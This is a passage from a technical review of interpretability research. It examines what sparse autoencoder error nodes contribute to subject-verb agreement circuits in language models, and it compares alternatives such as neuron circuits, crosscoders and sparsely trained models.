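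Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used a fairer comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but purely random vectors don't reflect this. Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching statistics. At layer 6, these changes had about the same effect as the SAE error. At other layers, their effect was generally closer to the SAE error's than that of purely random vectors, but the match varied considerably.

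SAE errors thus do roughly as much damage as other changes of the same size in directions that the model normally uses. This makes it more plausible that the errors contain real information, but such changes can also disrupt later layers without carrying any information relevant to the verb.

An activation built from SAE features without the error term may still be an unusual input for the model. A real activation in GPT-2 sits on a plateau, a region where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, matching some of the features' statistics and geometry, and found no such plateau around these activations.

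### The error nodes before the verb

The team that repeated the faithfulness test on Gemma-2-2B also tried to find out what the error nodes do in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". In the circuit that Marks and colleagues published for this structure, the error nodes with the highest attribution scores are at the last token, here "hate". The scores seem reliable for these nodes, since the scores of the residual errors at "that" and "hate" correlated almost perfectly with the exact effects of swapping those errors.

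In the circuit, attention moves the main information about the subject to the last token at layer 16, and a feature for plural subjects follows at layer 18. But the circuit also contains error nodes at the last token in earlier layers. The two sentences of a pair differ only in the subject, so their activations at the last token can differ only because of what attention has moved there. An error node with a nonzero score before layer 16 must therefore contain something that depends on the subject's number.

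The team also noticed that these early error nodes have strong edges to one another but not to the features in the same layers. They proposed that the error nodes are intermediate steps in computing the plural-subject feature.

### Restoring the features

To test this idea, the team started from the ablation that lowers faithfulness to 0.13, which replaces the last-token residual errors with averages in every layer except 24 and 25. They then restored selected features to their pre-ablation values and measured how much of the margin came back.

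If the errors only help to compute the plural-subject feature, restoring that feature should bring faithfulness back to 1. The results partly supported this idea. Restoring one feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the variant of the test. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect. The results were similar when the team applied the procedure to all tokens and included the attention and MLP features.

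Even a full recovery would not have proved the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher erases the subject's number from every activation in the first ten layers, then resets the layer-18 features that carry it. The model will probably produce the right verb again, but this doesn't mean that the early layers contain only unfinished versions of those features. Resetting a feature that carries the answer can repair almost any earlier damage. A separate route through the error nodes may also have the same effect on the verb as the restored features.

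The test is more informative about the layers after the restored features. Most of the margin came back even though the residual errors in layers 20 to 23 were still ablated. So once the right features are active at layers 18 and 19, the subject's number can mostly reach the output without those errors. The errors before and around layer 18 seem to matter more.

### Which layers matter most?

The team next ablated the errors in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1 when these layers were before layer 10. In the early and middle layers, ablating features with similar total attribution scores reduced faithfulness even less.

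Swapping the errors in windows of eight layers did far more damage, and significantly more than swapping features with a higher total score. Each score is for swapping a single node, so the sum of eight scores can miss the effect of changing all eight errors together. The comparison is also imperfect because few features at the last token in these layers are important, and an error node is a whole vector.

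When the team ablated all errors from layer 0 up to a progressively later layer, faithfulness fell gradually, with a sharper drop at layer 18, and reached zero only in the late layers. Together, the tests suggest that layers 11 to 18 are the critical range. Ablating the errors in those layers reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

The gradual fall is evidence against a single missed feature that arrives at the last token at one layer and then stays in the residual stream. Removing its error once would erase that feature, so further ablations would have no further effect. A gradual fall could come from one feature that grows over several layers or from several missed features that arrive at different layers. It may also occur because attention keeps copying the subject's number from earlier tokens, whose errors were left intact.

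All of these ablations may understate the errors' importance because of self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the part removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Removing a few errors may therefore do little harm, while removing eight layers of them may also disable the backups. This makes a small effect weak evidence that the removed errors are unimportant.

### Two surprising results

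The team expected zero ablation to make restoration harder, because it gives later layers a more unusual input than mean ablation does. But restoring features from layer 18 onwards worked better with zero ablation. With 100 restored features in layers 16 to 19, faithfulness reached 1.0.

Without restoration, zero ablation did more harm than mean ablation, at least in the short windows. This may be because zero ablation removes the constant part of an error, which mean ablation keeps. If later layers need this part to compute the number features, zero ablation would do more damage at first, but restoring those features could repair it. This doesn't explain why the final score after restoration was higher with zero ablation than with mean ablation. One possibility the team did not test is that the mean errors, which come from intact runs, don't fit the altered activations in the ablated run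 and interfere with the restored features.

The error node at layer 24 was also surprising. It is the only error node in the circuit with a negative score, so it seems to push the model towards the wrong verb form. Yet the edges into it from two earlier features have some of the highest positive weights in the circuit.

The node can have a negative score even though the edges from the two features are strongly positive, because its score combines all of its inputs. For example, if the two features contribute 1.5 through the error and its other inputs contribute −2.0, the node scores −0.5. The negative part may also come from the SAE, because the error can compensate when a feature switches on at its threshold. The layer-24 node may thus contain a correction to the features at its own site rather than a preference for the wrong verb. The errors in the last two layers responded differently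 to restoration, so one explanation may not fit every error node.

### One feature built up over several layers

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes an idea called cross-layer superposition. Since every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each computing part of a feature. This is most natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. If the plural-subject feature were computed this way, it would be complete only after several layers had added their parts.

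The gradual fall in the ablation tests and the success of restoration both fit this explanation. The original version, which had only one feature, does not fit the results of the repair, which took about 25 features and was still incomplete under mean ablation. The team now thinks many features in layers 18 and 19 may be built up this way.

A gap in the explanation is that an unfinished feature is still a direction in the residual stream, and an SAE could learn it. Size may be the reason it does not. Suppose five layers each add 2 to a feature's strength, and the SAE pays a price of λ = 20 for each active feature:

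| Layers that have contributed | Strength | Squared error saved | Worth the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | Yes |

The feature stays in the error after the first two layers and then moves into the dictionary, but the same pattern would appear if a single layer produced a weak feature and later layers amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues note that amplification could also explain the gradual growth they saw in their features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a feature that persists through several layers and one that several layers form together.

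### Features that the SAEs missed

The errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. The linear error that Engels and colleagues found is evidence that such features exist. These missing features could feed into the features in layers 18 and 19, which would explain why restoration works. They could also affect the verb by other routes, which would explain why restoration is incomplete.

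The team finds this unconvincing because about twelve SAEs in a row would have to miss the same feature, even though agreement is very common in English. That objection is strong only if SAEs make independent mistakes, and they don't seem to. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the experiment on GPT-2 small, tokens with unusually harmful reconstructions at one layer also tended to have them at other layers. Neighbouring residual SAEs receive similar activations and have the same trade-off between error and sparsity, so a signal that the layer 11 SAE leaves out to stay sparse may be left out at layer 12 too.

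SAE training penalizes a feature at each token where it is active, which discourages features that are active at many tokens. The subject's number might be such a feature, since the model may need to carry it over many words until the verb. However, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B do learn some very frequent signals, including a token's position in the text and its part of speech, so frequency alone does not keep a signal out of the dictionary.

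*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows theoretically when an SAE can stably leave a feature in the error. This can happen if the feature varies widely while the features in the dictionary are inactive, but not if it is present only when a more general feature is active. For example, if "Labrador" appears only with "dog", an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the Labrador direction into its dog feature. Similarly, a plural-subject signal that appeared only with a general noun-phrase feature should partly end up in that feature.

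### Redundant older mechanisms

The team also suggests that the errors contain cruder mechanisms for agreement, which the model learned earlier in training and keeps because they do no harm. Self-repair shows that models can have several components for the same job. But if the features were a complete newer mechanism, faithfulness would stay high when the errors are ablated, and it instead falls to 0.13. The team considers this effect too large for a side mechanism. To defend the idea, one would have to argue that the newer mechanism still depends on the older one, but then the older one would not be redundant.

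There is also no evidence about when during training the contents of the errors developed. Researchers could look for this in Pythia, whose training checkpoints are public, but the relative-clause study covered only the finished Gemma model.

### Unusual inputs to later layers

The errors might be necessary even if they contain no information about number that matters for the verb. Later layers were trained on complete activations and may fail to compute the plural-subject feature if part of their input is missing. Such problems can grow from layer to layer because later SAEs receive activations that earlier replacements have altered, as *ReSAE* (2026) also notes.

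A reader of the relative-clause study suggested testing this by separating the linear and nonlinear errors. If only the nonlinear error were needed, he wrote, the explanation would be rather boring, because the errors would just be keeping the later layers' input normal. If the linear error were needed, the intermediate steps might be weak signals spread over several directions. For example, such a signal might have a squared length of 2λ, divided equally among three directions. A feature for one direction would then reduce the loss by only about 0.67λ but add a penalty of λ, so training would leave all three in the error.

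The team replied that swapping in an error from the partner sentence makes the partner's verb form more likely. Unusual input might make the model less certain, but it would be unlikely to favour the partner's form so consistently. The reader agreed that this weakens the unusual-input explanation, though both causes could be at work. Restoration also succeeded after zero ablation, which is further evidence against that explanation, at least for the layers after 19, because those layers worked well even without most of the errors.

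But the swap shows only that the errors contain information about number, not that they contain a feature the SAE failed to learn. If an SAE represents a plural feature at 90% of its true strength, the other 10% is in the error. Swapping that 10% would also favour the partner's verb, even though the SAE has learned the feature.

### Attempts to look inside the errors

The team hoped to test cross-layer superposition with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers and reconstructs all of them from one shared set of features. If the plural-subject feature is spread over several layers, a crosscoder should be able to represent it as one feature with a separate direction for each layer. The team could then have checked whether using these directions made the errors less important. They never ran the test because many of the crosscoder's features never became active and its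 reconstructions were not accurate enough.

Even a well-trained crosscoder could have been misleading. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of several models, including Gemma-2-2B. Each feature's output weights were spread over more than seven layers on average, but when they zeroed the input from one layer at a time, the feature's activation depended on only about two. A plural-subject feature with large output weights from layer 11 to layer 18 would therefore not prove that the model builds it up over all those layers.

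One member of the team used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector, to test whether errors contain logical combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two facts is true. The test sentences were statements about cities by "Alice" or "Bob", some of them false, and were unrelated to subject-verb agreement. At first, the probes predicted these combinations more accurately from the errors than from the SAE reconstructions. But they also predicted the basic facts more accurately from the errors, which suggested a problem with the probes.

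The errors' apparent advantage over the activations probably came from the training method, which was sensitive to the length of the vectors. The errors were only about half as long as the activations. With regularised logistic regression, a more reliable method here, accuracy rose everywhere and the full residual stream gave the best results. An error is computed from the activation, so it can't contain information that the activation lacks, but it could make information easier for a linear probe to find.

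### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

The most useful next step would be to replace the errors with real errors from other sentences instead of averages or zeros. Researchers could take the last-token residual errors in layers 11 to 17 from two other sentences with the same structure, one whose subject has the same number as the original and one whose subject has the opposite number. Both replacements would be about equally unnatural next to the original sentence's features. If the errors only keep the input normal, both replacements should have a similar effect. If the errors' information about number matters, the opposite-number errors should reduce the margin much more.

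Two further tests could separate the remaining explanations:

- **Holding the later features fixed:** Researchers insert the opposite-number errors again but keep the features in layers 18 and 19 at their original values. Any remaining effect must reach the verb by another route.
- **Removing one error at a time:** Researchers average out the error at a single layer, freeze all later attention and MLP outputs at their original values, and measure the plural-subject feature at layer 18. They repeat this for each layer from 11 to 17.

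| Explanation | Opposite-number errors | With later features fixed | Loss of the plural feature when one error is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature built up over layers | Margin falls | Little effect | Grows from layer to layer |
| Missed feature that persists | Margin falls | Depends on its other routes | Jumps at one layer, then stays level |
| Separate older mechanism | Margin falls | Margin still falls | Small at every layer |
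| Unusual inputs | Same as same-number errors | Same as same-number errors | Small at every layer |

If swapping in the opposite-number errors reduces the margin, researchers could repeat the swap with only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the errors. An effect from the linear part would suggest that the errors contain features the SAE missed or only partly learned, while an effect from the nonlinear part would suggest that they contain leftovers from features it already has.

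*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) offers a more detailed way to check the last explanation. It inserts an SAE reconstruction at one layer and compares the resulting activations with the original ones after different numbers of further layers. A large initial difference means the reconstruction itself is poor, while a small one that grows means later layers amplify it. Researchers could apply this to the plural-subject feature on agreement sentences to see whether the loss appears as soon as the error is removed or develops on the way to layer 18.

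## Do other units of analysis leave less unexplained?

Some alternatives to SAE features have no error term, but none explains agreement completely. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons keeps almost the whole agreement margin without error nodes. However, it leaves out the attention that carries the subject's number to the verb, and many of its neurons are hard to describe.

### Why neurons have no error

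An MLP works in two steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, it first turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into one of 14,336, using a nonlinear function that treats each of the 14,336 positions separately. It then multiplies the result by a matrix called the down-projection, which brings it back to 4,096 numbers. The 14,336 numbers in between are what most researchers mean by the MLP's neurons. If hᵥ is the activation of neuron v and wᵥ is its column in the down-projection, the MLP's output is

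y = Σᵥ hᵥ wᵥ.

Like an SAE's reconstruction, this is a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths, but it is exact. The drawback is that most neurons are active at every token, while an SAE uses around 100 features. A neuron circuit can still be small, because mean ablation sets every neuron outside it to a constant. The circuit only needs the neurons that carry information about the particular sentence.

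### About 200 neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues tested this on the agreement data from Marks and colleagues. For each of the four sentence structures, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 MLP neurons per token. They compared these neurons with coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and with features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 32,768 features per site. The SAE circuits could include error nodes that passed the threshold.

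When the nodes were chosen with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Relevance patching closed this gap. About 200 neurons then gave a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness score near 0, averaged over the four structures. As in the feature circuits, the same neuron at two tokens counts as two nodes.

The comparison favors the SAEs because it counts each error node in Llama as a single node, even though the node is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

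Arora and colleagues also chose nodes without partner sentences, comparing each activation with zero instead. The neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the other sites, whether the test used mean or zero ablation.

### Why neurons did badly before

These results seem to contradict Marks and colleagues, who needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to recover half of the margin. But that paper used "neuron" for any coordinate of an MLP output, an attention output or the residual stream, so its MLP nodes came after the down-projection.

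The number of nodes a circuit needs can depend heavily on whether they are taken before or after the down-projection. Suppose a single neuron switches on for plural subjects, and the down-projection spreads its effect over all 4,096 coordinates of the output. One node captures the whole effect before the down-projection, but if every output coordinate carries an equal part, a circuit needs 2,048 nodes to capture half of it afterwards.

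Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function is the reason. It acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning the model's concepts with individual neurons. No such function acts separately on each coordinate of an MLP output. One could rotate the output and adjust the later weights to match, and the model would compute much the same thing with entirely different coordinates.

In the experiments with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons from before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The neurons' attribution scores varied more and included more extreme values, so fewer nodes added up to the same total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

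The scoring method may explain another part of the earlier result. Jafari and colleagues defined neurons as Marks and colleagues did, but got more faithful neuron circuits with relevance patching than with integrated gradients.

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues repeat the comparison on two Gemma models. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The neuron circuits came close to the SAE circuits, but Arora and colleagues describe the gap as substantially narrowed rather than closed. The results for Gemma-2-9B were similar. The strongest result for neurons therefore comes from Llama, and their advantage over MLP outputs holds in all three models.

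The factor of 100 applies only to MLPs, but the 50,000 neurons in Gemma also include coordinates of the attention outputs and residual stream. Dividing 50,000 by 100 is therefore not valid, even though the result, 500, matches the number of nodes in the feature circuit.

### What the neuron circuits leave out

Arora and colleagues tested one kind of site at a time. They replaced the nodes outside the circuit with averages and let the rest of the model compute as usual. When the circuit is made of MLP neurons, every attention head therefore keeps working, even though none is in the circuit.

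Attention has to carry the subject's number to the last token. For "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron circuit has nodes on "secretaries", "near" and "cars", but none for the transfer to "cars". It doesn't show which heads make that transfer or why they attend to the subject.

Leaving attention on also changes the zero point of the scale. Suppose the intact model has a margin of 4.0, and attention alone produces a margin of 1.0 when all the MLP neurons have their average values. If a circuit of 200 neurons reaches 3.9, its faithfulness is

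(3.9 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.97.

The 1.0 that attention produces by itself cancels out of the calculation. By this score, the circuit captures almost everything the MLPs contribute, but that may not be the whole mechanism for agreement.

This test also leaves the residual stream intact, although residual-stream errors did the most damage in the feature circuits. Replacing MLP features with neurons removes a less harmful kind of error, while the residual-stream errors disappear because the test doesn't decompose the residual stream. Researchers could also leave the residual stream intact in a feature circuit by using only the MLP SAEs. The most direct comparison would be between such a circuit without error nodes and a circuit of MLP neurons.

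### Adding attention to the circuit

A circuit can include attention without bringing back the errors. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 MLP neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight heads each. They searched for the circuit using sentences with subjects like "The key to the cabinet", and it also worked for other sentence structures and for real sentences from Wikipedia. The head carries the subject's number along a single dimension.

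Yao and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency instead of faithfulness and completeness. Necessity is the share of the agreement margin that disappears when the circuit's nodes are replaced with averages. For sufficiency, they give the nodes the values they have on the partner sentence and measure how far the model moves towards its behaviour on that sentence:

sufficiency = (G − G′) / (G − Gₚ).

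Here G is the margin on the original sentence, G′ is the margin after the swap, and Gₚ is the margin on the partner, all with the original sentence's verb form first. If G is 3.5, Gₚ is −3.5 and G′ is −1.4, the sufficiency is 4.9 / 7.0 = 0.70.

They chose this measure because it is hard to say what counts as the rest of the model when testing a single head or neuron. But the rest of the model works normally during the swap, so the 18 neurons may depend on thousands of others outside the circuit. The faithfulness test would switch those others off, so the 18 can't be compared directly with the 200 in Llama.

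The same project shows a practical advantage of neurons. Following a circuit through training with SAEs would require researchers to train new ones for each checkpoint, or reuse old ones and accept larger errors. Neurons are available at every checkpoint, so Yao and colleagues could see that Pythia-1B learns agreement within the first 2% of training and then keeps reorganising the circuit. Early on, two heads carry the subject's number, but later a third head takes over. Many of the relevant neurons stay the same throughout.

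### Can people interpret the neurons?

A unit without an error node is an improvement only if someone can say what the unit represents. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons in Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. The ratings for subject-verb agreement cover the 30 features and 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause.

| | Random sample | Largest effects on agreement |
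|---|---|---|
| Features | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 |

Features that matter for agreement were rated easier to interpret than random features, but neurons that matter for agreement were not rated easier than random neurons. The neurons in the Llama circuit come from before the down-projection and the rated neurons do not, so the ratings don't show how well people would understand the Llama neurons.

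Marks and colleagues recruited the raters, who were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, from a Slack channel. The raters often named a topic, such as politics, and missed grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the scores of some agreement features and neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested neurons of the right kind in small language models trained on children's stories. A language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other texts. For ordinary models, the average accuracy was between 57% and 67%, compared with 50% by chance. However, these neurons were chosen at random, and those in an agreement circuit could be easier to describe.

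Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a circuit of 500 nodes for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The overall pattern makes sense. On the subject and the preposition after it, the circuit generally has neurons from the middle layers that respond to the number of a noun. On the last noun, it has neurons from very late layers that respond to the number of the verb. The individual neurons are less tidy:

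| Layer | Strongest positive activations | Strongest negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Plural nouns in several languages | Not described |
| 19 | Plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, less clearly | Plural subjects in English |
| 30 | The English pronoun "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| 30 | The end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural nouns and verbs in languages other than English |

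Unlike an SAE feature's activation, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign may need its own description. The neuron with the highest score on the last noun responds to "it" and to Russian words. Its link to singular subjects is easy to see in English, but "singular" would be a poor description of everything it does.

Automatic descriptions of neurons often miss the connection with grammar. The neuron that responds to English plural subjects has two descriptions, one mentioning the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and the other direct references to objects or concepts. Arora and colleagues had to look at the example texts to see the connection. The descriptions were also written for the chat version of Llama, whereas the agreement experiments used the base version, so some may not fit the base version's neurons.

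They acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. For tasks other than agreement, they removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every circuit and seemed to carry no information about the task.

### Do the same neurons recur?

A circuit that explains agreement in general should use many of the same neurons across sentences. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this kind of overlap on six other tasks, including addition and name completion, in models such as Gemma-2-2B. It selected the highest-scoring 10% of neurons for each prompt, then measured what share of them were also in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. The median share was about 4%. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, it was 78% to 89%, depending on the scoring method.

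This is less damaging for the agreement circuits than it seems. In Gemma-2-2B, 10% of the neurons is about 24,000, over 100 times as many as in the Llama circuit. Most of those neurons may have little effect on the answer and could easily drop out of the circuit from one prompt to the next. Agreement sentences from a template are also more alike than many questions in the other tasks. Still, a circuit based on average scores can misrepresent individual sentences, and the results for Llama are averages over 40 pairs.

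The neuron circuits' one clear strength was that they were specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons harmed that task far more than removing another task's neurons. With whole heads and MLPs, it made little difference which task's circuit was removed. Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that feature circuits don't provide units that are both consistent and specific.

### Fewer SAEs and no error nodes

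Another way to avoid error nodes is to keep the SAEs but use so few that the model still works without the errors. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*. They placed four SAEs on the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and left out all the errors.

Less loss builds up with fewer SAEs. In the earlier example, where each SAE keeps 90% of the signal about grammatical number, four SAEs would keep 66% of it, while SAEs after all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B would keep about 1%.

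Caples and colleagues also object to error nodes on principle, because such nodes favor bad SAEs. The worse an SAE is, the more information ends up in its error node, and the fewer nodes a circuit needs. In the extreme case, an SAE outputs zero for every activation, so the error is the whole activation. With such SAEs at every site, a circuit made only of error nodes would be perfectly faithful and very small, but it would explain nothing. Without error nodes, a better SAE should generally give a more faithful circuit of the same size.

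Their second change is to choose all the features together. Attribution methods score each feature separately, which can leave a circuit with pieces of different routes. Suppose the subject's number can travel from feature A₁ to B₁ or from A₂ to B₂, and the scores are:

| | Earlier feature | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | A₁: 0.09 | B₁: 0.11 |
| Route 2 | A₂: 0.11 | B₂: 0.09 |

A threshold of 0.10 keeps B₁ and A₂. Neither route is complete, so the circuit transmits nothing.

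Caples and colleagues instead train a mask that switches each feature on or off at each token. During training, the mask can take values between 0 and 1, which gradually move towards either 0 or 1. The training rewards circuits whose margin matches the full model's and penalises large circuits. In the example, this would favour a complete route, such as A₁ and B₁.

For agreement across a relative clause, the masks gave more faithful circuits with fewer features than integrated gradients, but the difference was smaller than for two tasks about Python code. Ablating all 55 features in one agreement circuit reduced the margin to zero, so together they were necessary. Caples and colleagues also ablated five random sets of 14 features from both the circuit and the full model, and the two margins were mostly similar, though random sets are a fairly weak test. They report that one circuit reached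 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features, but they don't say for which task.

Training the mask on the margin itself could select features that produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, so Caples and colleagues checked completeness. Integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on that measure. A reader also found a bug in the code that calculates the average activations. The bug adds random errors to the values used for ablation, and it is unclear how much this affected the results.

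The method's main weakness is that it reveals little about the layers between the SAEs. A second reader pointed out that a single SAE at the end of the model would recover nearly all of the model's behaviour but reveal almost nothing about how the model produces it. Four SAEs are better than one, but they still leave gaps of around ten layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the errors that mattered most for agreement across a relative clause were in layers 11 to 18, a range that would fit into one such gap. Caples and colleagues accept that their circuits show which information matters, but not how or when the model computes it.

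Information that the SAEs miss is still missing here. A circuit with error nodes shows it as a triangle. Here it appears only as lower faithfulness, and a well-chosen mask may hide part of the shortfall by using other features to make up the margin.

### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can also train a new language model whose own parts are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues (2025) do this by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each part connects to few others and the circuits are compact. Korznikov and colleagues limit the activations instead. In each layer of their main model, only the eight strongest of 8,192 MLP neurons can be active at a token. In the test with automatic descriptions, accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

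They found circuits for 16 story prompts, such as "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", where the next word is "eat". The nodes are all MLP neurons, as in the Llama circuits. With 20 neurons, the mean faithfulness was 1.01 and the median completeness score was 0.12. A completeness score of 0.12 means that removing the circuit cuts the word's probability to 12% of its original value. Both scores are ratios of the probability of one word, with zero ablation and no subtraction for an empty circuit, so they can't be compared directly with the agreement scores.

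For some prompts, the model had more than one way to reach its prediction. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", 20 neurons were enough to predict "mirror" with full confidence, but removing them still left the word with 63% of its original probability.

The model has five layers and is limited to simple stories, and none of the prompts tests agreement. But it allows a rare check of SAEs against a known answer. In every layer, the MLP output is exactly a sum of at most eight known directions, so a sparse dictionary can represent it without error. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer with the right number of features and the right number active at a time. It still left an error of 3.8%, and its features matched the true directions poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47. Some SAE error can therefore come from how SAEs are trained, even when a sparse dictionary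 could represent the activation exactly.

### What each option gains and gives up

Transcoder graphs, such as those produced by Hanna and colleagues' software, still contain error nodes, and they also leave attention patterns unexplained.

Neurons combined with attention heads look most promising for agreement, because they avoid reconstruction errors and include the step that moves the subject's number to the verb. The evidence comes from one billion-parameter model and covers the main channel rather than the whole margin.

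| Unit | Gains | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features with error nodes | Covers attention, MLPs and the residual stream, and reproduces the model exactly | Has whole vectors with no interpretation |
| MLP neurons | No errors, no extra training, one number per node | Leaves out attention, and many neurons have mixed meanings |
| MLP neurons and attention heads | Also shows how the subject's number reaches the verb | May depend on many neurons outside the circuit |
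| A few residual SAEs with a trained mask | Readable features and no error nodes, even in a 9B model | Discards what the SAEs miss and skips the layers in between |
| Transcoder graphs | Exact connections between features on a given prompt | Keeps error nodes and doesn't explain attention patterns |
| Models trained to be sparse | Exact units that are also fairly easy to describe | Explains a new, smaller model, so far without a test on agreement |

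## What does a small agreement circuit explain when error nodes carry much of the effect?

A small circuit can show which features influence the verb and suggest what each one does. It can't fully explain how the model gets from the subject to the verb if part of that computation passes through error nodes. The clearest examples are the two circuits for agreement across a relative clause that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand, which have 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B.

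The circuits are this small because people had to label the nodes. Marks and colleagues tuned the node threshold to get a small circuit with a faithfulness above 0.2, and got 0.21 for both models. The match between the scores therefore comes from the tuning and is not a finding about the models.

### The algorithm in the drawings

After "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb should be "have". In the Pythia circuit, some features at "girls" detect that the subject is plural, and others at "that" detect the start of a clause. At "sees", attention brings in the subject's number, and further features promote "have" over "has".

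| Group in the Pythia circuit | Token | Layers | Features | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun-number detectors | "girls" | Embedding to 4 | 48 | 8 |
| Detectors for the start of a clause or phrase | "that" | 2–3 | 5 | 4 |
| Clause-end detectors and verb-form promoters | "sees" | 4–5 | 16 | 5 |

Marks and colleagues describe two pathways through these groups. In one, the features for the subject's number promote matching verb forms in general. The other starts with the same features but uses the boundary detectors to move information about the number to the end of the clause.

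Gemma's circuit also has noun-phrase number trackers, which are residual-stream features in layers 11 to 18. A tracker detects the number of a phrase's main noun and stays active until the phrase ends. One in layer 12 is active throughout noun phrases with a plural main noun, except on singular distractors inside them. In the example, it should be active on "girls" and "sees" but not on "the teacher".

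The trackers give a readable account of how the model keeps the subject's number across the clause. But layers 11 to 18 are also where the residual errors at the last token matter most, so the trackers may be only part of how the model does this.

Nobody could label the error nodes by reading them, so Marks and colleagues labelled each one by its position or group, and drew it outside the boxes if the label was ambiguous. An error node at the subject can therefore appear under "noun number detection" because of its neighbours, without any evidence of what it contains. The problem is greatest at the start of the clause, where four of the nine nodes are error nodes.

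### Do the features do what their labels suggest?

The safest conclusion is that the features exist and affect the verb. In the test on 30 inputs, their estimated effects were close to the exact ones, and Solinsky and Pakhomov could change the verb by editing number features in their own SAEs. The labels are less certain, because people chose them mainly by looking at texts on which a feature is active, and Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks.

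The labels of the boundary detectors, for example, must be incomplete. A feature that only detected "that" would have the same activation after "The girl" and "The girls", so its attribution score would be zero. Since these features passed the threshold, their activations must depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. The labels describe where the features are active but omit the information about number through which they affect the verb.

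A pure boundary detector could also be essential to the model without appearing in the circuit, and neither the search nor the faithfulness test would reveal the omission. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) explains why a model needs to find the boundaries of a relative clause. A verb inside the clause agrees with the clause's subject and a verb after it agrees with the main subject, so a model that gets the boundaries wrong will often choose the wrong form.

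### Needed, but not enough

Some of the features are necessary, because ablating a few of them eliminates the margin even with every error node in place. This doesn't show that all 69 features in the Pythia circuit are necessary.

The features are also not sufficient. The circuit keeps only 21% of the margin, even with its 17 error nodes in place and the first third of the model running normally, neither of which the labels describe. The 69 features would probably keep even less of the margin without the error nodes.

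Still, a circuit that scores 0.21 may contain more than a fifth of the mechanism. In the earlier three-stage example, a circuit that carries 60% of the signal at every stage keeps about 22% overall. A circuit with two complete stages and 21% of the third would score about the same, even though all of its loss is in one stage.

Researchers could tell the two cases apart by adding all the missing nodes of one stage at a time. In the first case, completing any one stage would raise the score to about 0.36. In the second, completing the third stage would raise it to 1, and completing any other stage would leave it unchanged.

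### What does an edge to an error node mean?

Many edges to and from error nodes don't show a step in the computation, even though edges are supposed to show the steps between features. An edge's weight measures only direct influence, with all the nodes in between held constant. Between the residual SAEs of two neighbouring layers, those nodes are the later layer's attention and MLP outputs. Holding them constant leaves only the residual stream as a connection, and it copies the vector unchanged.

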